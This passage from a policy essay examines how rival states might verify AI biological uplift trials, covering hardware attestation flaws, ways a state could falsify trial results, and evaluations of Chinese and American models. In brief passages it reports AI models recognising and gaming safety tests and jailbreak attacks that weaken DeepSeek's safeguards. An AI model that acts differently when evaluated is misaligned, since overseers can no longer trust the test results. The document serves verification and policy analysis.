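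The pilot is good evidence that a company and a friendly evaluator can protect each other's secrets, but weaker evidence that rivals can. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that the testers could not inspect all of Google's code. Google also provided the cloud computers and the service that verified the attestation. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement, but a rival state might well refuse. The pilot also ran on a single graphics processor, whereas the largest models need many, and the paper leaves tests on linked processors to future work.

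### Doubts about the hardware

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart assume that a well-resourced government will try to cheat. They doubt that existing AI chips could withstand such an attacker. NVIDIA did not design its sealed mode to resist advanced physical attacks, and current chips have not had enough real-world testing to justify confidence. They estimated that it would become feasible in one to four years to prove that a state had trained, tested and deployed the same model, but they were unsure whether this would require new chips.

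Their concern about physical attacks was justified. By 2026, security researchers had attached equipment to the memory connections of fully updated Intel servers and extracted the keys that sign attestations. With those keys, they could run work outside the sealed environment and still pass NVIDIA's check. A government could use the same method to produce a valid attestation for a test it never ran.

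If A keeps the machine, A might extract the key and forge the results. If B keeps it, B might steal A's model. Keeping the machine at a guarded site in a third country would reduce both risks, but the two states would then depend on the guards as well as the chip.

They would also depend on the manufacturer. According to Trask and colleagues, the protection holds as long as the cloud provider and the chipmaker don't collude. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are American companies, so China would have reason to doubt that assumption if the United States presented the result. The states could repeat the test on chips from several manufacturers, much as Perry and Zhukov combine two hash functions. The drawback, according to Schnabl and colleagues, is that a thief could get the secrets by defeating only one chip, even though a forger would have to defeat them all.

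Even on secure hardware, A could test a weaker model in place of its newest one, as in the review described earlier. If customers used the newest model on secure hardware too, B could check that its hash matched the tested model's. For a secret model, Scher and Thiergart suggest repeating part of the training run and checking that it produces the same model.

An attestation also would not show that the testers had elicited the model's full ability. Scher and Thiergart think proving sufficient elicitation may be impossible for very advanced systems.

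### Where the comparison with warheads fails

The zero-knowledge method shows only that a warhead, which an inspector can measure again, matches another object known to be genuine. An uplift trial is a past event, so it can't be measured again, and there is no genuine copy to compare it with. B wants to know whether ordinary people did better because they had the model, and the answer depends on things that happened outside any computer.

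False data can be committed just as securely as true data. Suppose 15% of novices would succeed at a task with or without A's model. A assigns 80 people to each group by an honest public draw, then secretly coaches 20 people in the model group until all of them succeed. About nine of the other 60 succeed without coaching, so the model group's success rate is 29 ÷ 80, or 36%. The apparent gain is 21 percentage points, enough to cross the 20-point danger level in the earlier example. Every file accurately records what participants typed and how graders scored them, so every code matches, and a reviewer could open all the transcripts and find no alteration.

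| Part of the trial | What cryptography could show | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | The list of participants did not change | Whether they were really novices |
| Random assignment | The agreed random numbers decided the groups | Whether the people who took part were those on the list |
| Model access | Which model gave each answer | Whether staff coached anyone |
| Laboratory work | Instrument files did not change after commitment | Whose sample was in the instrument |
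| Human grading | The rubric and marks did not change after commitment | Whether the graders were honest |
| Analysis | The published effect follows from the marks | Whether the marks reflect real performance |

Cryptography can do more for written tests of a model, where software can ask the questions and grade the answers. A trial with human participants on computer-based tasks, like the one by Zhang and colleagues, falls in between. The software could record every question and answer, but it couldn't show who was at the keyboard or whether someone in the comparison group was using another model on a phone.

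Perry and Zhukov's system for warheads has the same problem, because it assumes that the records behind the codes are accurate. They argue that states have strong reasons to keep accurate records, because losing track of a warhead would be dangerous and foreign intelligence might notice a false location. Neither reason applies well to an uplift trial. A doesn't need accurate records of a trial it ran only to deceive B, and satellite images can't show whether a participant received coaching.

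Commitments would still make deception harder, because A would have to falsify the trial while it was running, before it knew whether an honest one would have served its purpose. Without commitments, A could run an honest trial and rewrite the files only if it disliked the result. In a trial as long as Active Site's, falsifying the trial as it ran could mean coaching people for eight weeks, and each of them could later tell someone.

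## Can a rival run its own trial instead?

State B could run its own trial instead of checking State A's, and choose the participants, graders and staff itself. A could not have coached those participants or written their transcripts. B could test A's model through access that A controls, or it could test an open-weight model of similar ability or a model of its own.

A good trial would change B's estimate a great deal. In the earlier calculation, B put the chance of danger at 0.44 after A's unsupported announcement. Suppose B then tests the same model in a trial that detects 95% of real dangers and gives a false alarm 5% of the time. A positive result would raise B's estimate to 0.94, and a negative one would lower it to 0.04. But if B's trial had only a 36% chance of detecting the danger, which was the Active Site trial's chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, a negative result would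 lower B's estimate only to 0.35.

### Which model B could test

| Model | What A must share | What A keeps secret | If B also finds uplift | If B finds none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's model, through controlled access | Many hours of use with safeguards off | Model weights; trial files | Strong support for A's finding | A conflict the states must explain |
| An open-weight model of similar ability | Test scores showing that the models are comparable | The model; trial files | A's finding becomes more plausible | Little, if A's model is stronger |
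| B's own model | Nothing | Everything | B has its own reason to stop | Little, if A's model is stronger |

With controlled access, A would run the model on its own computers and B's participants would send it questions. A could read those questions and learn what B was testing. It could also substitute a different model unless secure hardware confirmed which model had answered. The host's setup can also limit what the evaluators test. In July 2026, British and American evaluators assessed Kimi K3 before its Chinese developer, Moonshot, was due to publish the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the hosting setup restricted the evaluators to a selection of hacking tests. Their overall estimate rested on a single benchmark and was less certain than those for other models.

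An open-weight model avoids these problems because B can run it privately on its own machines. If novices gained from an open-weight model weaker than A's, B would have good reason to believe that A's model could help them too. B would learn much less from finding no gain, since A's more capable model might still help them. A positive result would also reveal a danger that a halt could not remove, because people would already have downloaded the open-weight model.

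B would probably most trust a trial on its own model, and it could run one without A's cooperation. If both states found uplift in their own models, each could stop based on evidence it had gathered itself. But a negative result from B would not refute A's finding, because the two models might differ.

### How governments have judged a rival's models

No government is publicly known to have run a biological uplift trial on a rival's model. The closest evidence comes from American tests of Chinese models in other fields. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek reported scores about level with those of American models released two months earlier, but CAISI (2026) found the model closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

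CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on a public science test, which suggests that it had set the model up correctly. It had also committed to its overall set of tests in advance. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from which tests each side used, and both sides could have reported their scores honestly. DeepSeek V4 scored 90% on the public science test, almost the same as Claude Opus 4.6 at 91%, but on CAISI's unpublished programming test it scored 44%, compared with 60% for Opus.

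The evaluation covered hacking, software, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, but not biological uplift. It found that DeepSeek V4, the rival's model, cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. A national evaluator that publishes results in a rival's favor gives foreign readers some reason to believe its unfavorable results too.

Politicians can make a government's test results harder for a rival to trust. MeriTalk reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented an earlier CAISI report on DeepSeek as a "groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI." In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a former State Department official writes that CAISI tested another DeepSeek model within a week of its release, but the results then sat inside the government for months. The official argues that joint assessments with allies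 would be harder for Beijing to dismiss as protectionism. The same article recommends using test results to justify restrictions and acting to weaken China's AI developers, so Chinese officials would have reason to question the tests' purpose.

Some American evidence is also secret. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in a joint report that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. The report has a classified annex, which China can't examine.

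Chinese responses have focused on American motives. After reports in October 2026 that Washington had told its agencies to stop using DeepSeek, a foreign ministry spokesperson objected to overstretching national security and politicizing trade and technology, according to IT之家's *外交部回应美政府要求机构停用 DeepSeek* (2026). 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) carried a Chinese journal's translation of an American think-tank report. The report cited a virology test on which DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6%, above a human average of 22.6%. The journal's introduction called the alleged security threats a means of lobbying for the suppression of China, and offered no competing measurement. Neither response concerned a CAISI test, so they are only indirect evidence of how Beijing would receive an uplift finding.

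### What Chinese evaluators have published

Chinese institutes have published biological tests of AI models, but apparently no uplift trial with human participants. The *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), by the Chinese safety organization Concordia AI, found that a later version of DeepSeek V4 beat human baselines on some biological benchmarks and might reduce the knowledge needed for tasks such as laboratory troubleshooting. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment but could not revise or veto it. Concordia AI also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for comparison, so evaluators on each side have tested the other's models.

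*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, acknowledges as a limitation that static tests can't capture the cumulative effect of AI help over a long period, which is much of what an uplift trial tries to measure.

Most Chinese developers publish far less. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from nine companies. Researchers could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, and only nine had one by launch. The companies may have run other tests privately.

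CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, has identified high risks in Chinese models, but ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that the institute mostly anonymizes the results. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, CAICT has observed that foreign evaluations emphasize frontier risks while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with domestic laws and values. Two states designing their own uplift trials might therefore start with different ideas of what to test.

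### When one state finds uplift and the other does not

Suppose A and B each test whether the same model helps novices write plans. As in the earlier example, 30 of A's 80 participants with the model succeed, compared with 12 of 80 without it. B tests 40 people in each group, and 10 succeed with the model compared with six without it. A announces a gain of 22.5 percentage points, above the agreed danger level of 20 points. B announces a gain of 10 points that is not statistically significant.

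The two trials' data may be compatible even though the announcements conflict. The 95% range for the gain is about 9 to 36 points in A's trial and −7 to 27 in B's. If the true gain was the same in both, the results would differ by at least this much by chance about one time in four. Even if A's success rates were exactly right, a trial as small as B's would fail to find a significant gain about a third of the time.

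Together, the two trials had 40 successes out of 120 with the model and 18 out of 120 without it. The gain is 18.3 percentage points, with a range of about 8 to 29, which puts it just below the danger level. The states would need to agree beforehand whether the combined figure decides the result or each trial must cross the danger level separately. Otherwise each government could choose the rule that gave the answer it wanted.

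Chance would be a poor explanation if B had tested 80 people in each group and found 12 successes in both. A difference that large would arise only about one time in 100 if the true gains were equal. The states would then have to consider other innocent causes:

- **Participants.** One state may have recruited people with more skill at using AI. Some of the novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues had experience in evaluating models or writing prompts.
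- **Tasks and comparison groups.** A task may be too hard to show moderate help, or the comparison group may have other sources of advice. Hong and colleagues let participants in the internet-only group read discussion forums but not post questions. Allowing questions could have raised that group's scores and made uplift look smaller.
- **Elicitation.** One state's trial may have drawn less out of the model. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often outperformed the novices using them.
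- **Model version.** Developers update models, and a trial can continue through a release. Zhang and colleagues added Claude Opus 4 halfway through collecting their data, although only 11% of participants used it.

A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that, within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognizing evaluations to doing so nearly as often as American models. If A's tasks resembled ordinary laboratory questions and B's resembled a safety test, the same model might help A's participants more than B's.

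The two states could tell several of these causes apart by exchanging harmless proxy protocols. Each would give the other its instructions, rubric and rules for recruiting participants, and both teams would run both protocols on the same open-weight model.

| Result of the exchange | Most likely cause of the conflict |
|---|---|
| Both teams find uplift on A's tasks, and neither finds it on B's | Tasks or rubric |
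| A's team finds uplift on both sets of tasks, and B's team on neither | Participants, elicitation or grading |
| The teams agree on every task | Model version, chance, or something specific to the secret trials |

The comparison groups would provide another clue, because they don't use the model. If B's internet-only group did much better than A's on the same tasks, B had probably recruited more capable people or given them more outside help. If those groups performed similarly but the groups with the model did not, elicitation would be the more likely cause of the difference. The teams could swap samples of participants' work to check whether their graders agreed.

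The exchange could not reveal which model version each state had used in its secret trial. A fixed set of harmless questions might expose a large difference between versions, much as CAISI used a public test to check its setup. Reducing the role of chance would require more participants.

The exchange would not rule out lying either, because B could find uplift in its own trial and deny it. Running its own trial would resolve B's doubts about A's result, but A would then have to decide whether to believe B.

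### What rivals can share without giving away capability

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives reasons to be cautious about sharing the methods of uplift trials. It assesses four kinds of work for the risk that cooperation could advance AI generally, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or create an opportunity for sabotage.

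They judge two of them relatively suitable for rivals. One is research on verification, or ways to confirm a claim about an AI system. This research can often deal with facts that both sides already know, although a state might hide a backdoor in a jointly built tool. The other is writing shared protocols and best practices, which mostly records existing knowledge, although states may still try to shape a standard to their own advantage.

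Rivals would find it harder to cooperate on shared infrastructure and evaluation methods, which Bucknall and colleagues take to include human uplift studies. They point out that a rival could copy an elicitation technique, such as telling a model to "think step by step," which began as a prompt that raised scores and later became part of how some models work. A precise measure of a dangerous ability could also guide someone trying to build a model that has it. They see less risk in work on abilities that aren't sensitive, and they don't conclude that rivals should avoid cooperating on evaluations.

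By this reasoning, A and B could safely exchange rules for random assignment, sample sizes, reporting and harmless tasks, but should keep their best elicitation methods secret. Elicitation would then be the hardest innocent explanation to rule out. Anterola and colleagues likewise want a shared measurement procedure for comparing companies' danger thresholds. Two rival states would need such a procedure even if they never shared a transcript.

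In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Because the two governments distrust each other, the agreement would also support each one's independent efforts to verify the other's compliance. These could draw on intelligence, records of electricity use, short-notice inspections and whistleblowers.

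The checks would cover computer chips and AI research, not biology. The draft bans training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10^22, so neither state would need to wait for an uplift finding before stopping. That avoids disputes over trials but is far stricter than a conditional halt. DeepSeek-R1, released in early 2025, already used about four times the proposed limit. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information, that the United States would give up its lead, and that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

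Their proposal would still be useful alongside uplift trials. B could run its own trial to help decide whether a danger was real, while independent monitoring of chips could show whether A had stopped training in response.

### Delay, cost, added danger and unequal access

If B began planning its trial only after A announced a positive finding, it might need more than a year to produce its own result, as the Active Site team did. In the meantime, A would have to either keep training a model it believed dangerous or stop alone. Starting both trials at the same time would remove much of the delay. Software tests are faster. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after its release, but they did not have to recruit or train novices.

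Cost is less of an obstacle for the United States or China. The former State Department official writing in Just Security estimates that $60 million a year could give CAISI a robust capacity, including regular tests of Chinese models. Qualified virologists and secure laboratories would be harder to find quickly.

A second trial would also create a second set of hazardous files and another group of people who have practiced the relevant tasks. If B designed its own tasks, it might discover a route to a weapon that A had missed. Using harmless proxies would reduce these risks. Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model would add less danger, because attackers can already try to do this themselves. In tests by Concordia AI, attacks designed to get around DeepSeek's safeguards lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100.

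Unequal access is the most serious objection. American evaluators can download China's open-weight models and run them without asking permission, but Chinese evaluators can't do the same with leading American models. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying it is willing to discuss AI on the basis of equality and mutual benefit. An agreement that let only one side test the other's models would be hard to reconcile with those terms.

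CAISI estimates an eight-month lag, so B could not simply wait for its own models to catch up. B might be able to confirm A's finding only by training the kind of model the halt was meant to prevent. A could instead let participants chosen by B use A's newest model on harmless tasks at a guarded site, without B's engineers present. B would learn something about the model's capabilities without getting its weights or A's elicitation methods.
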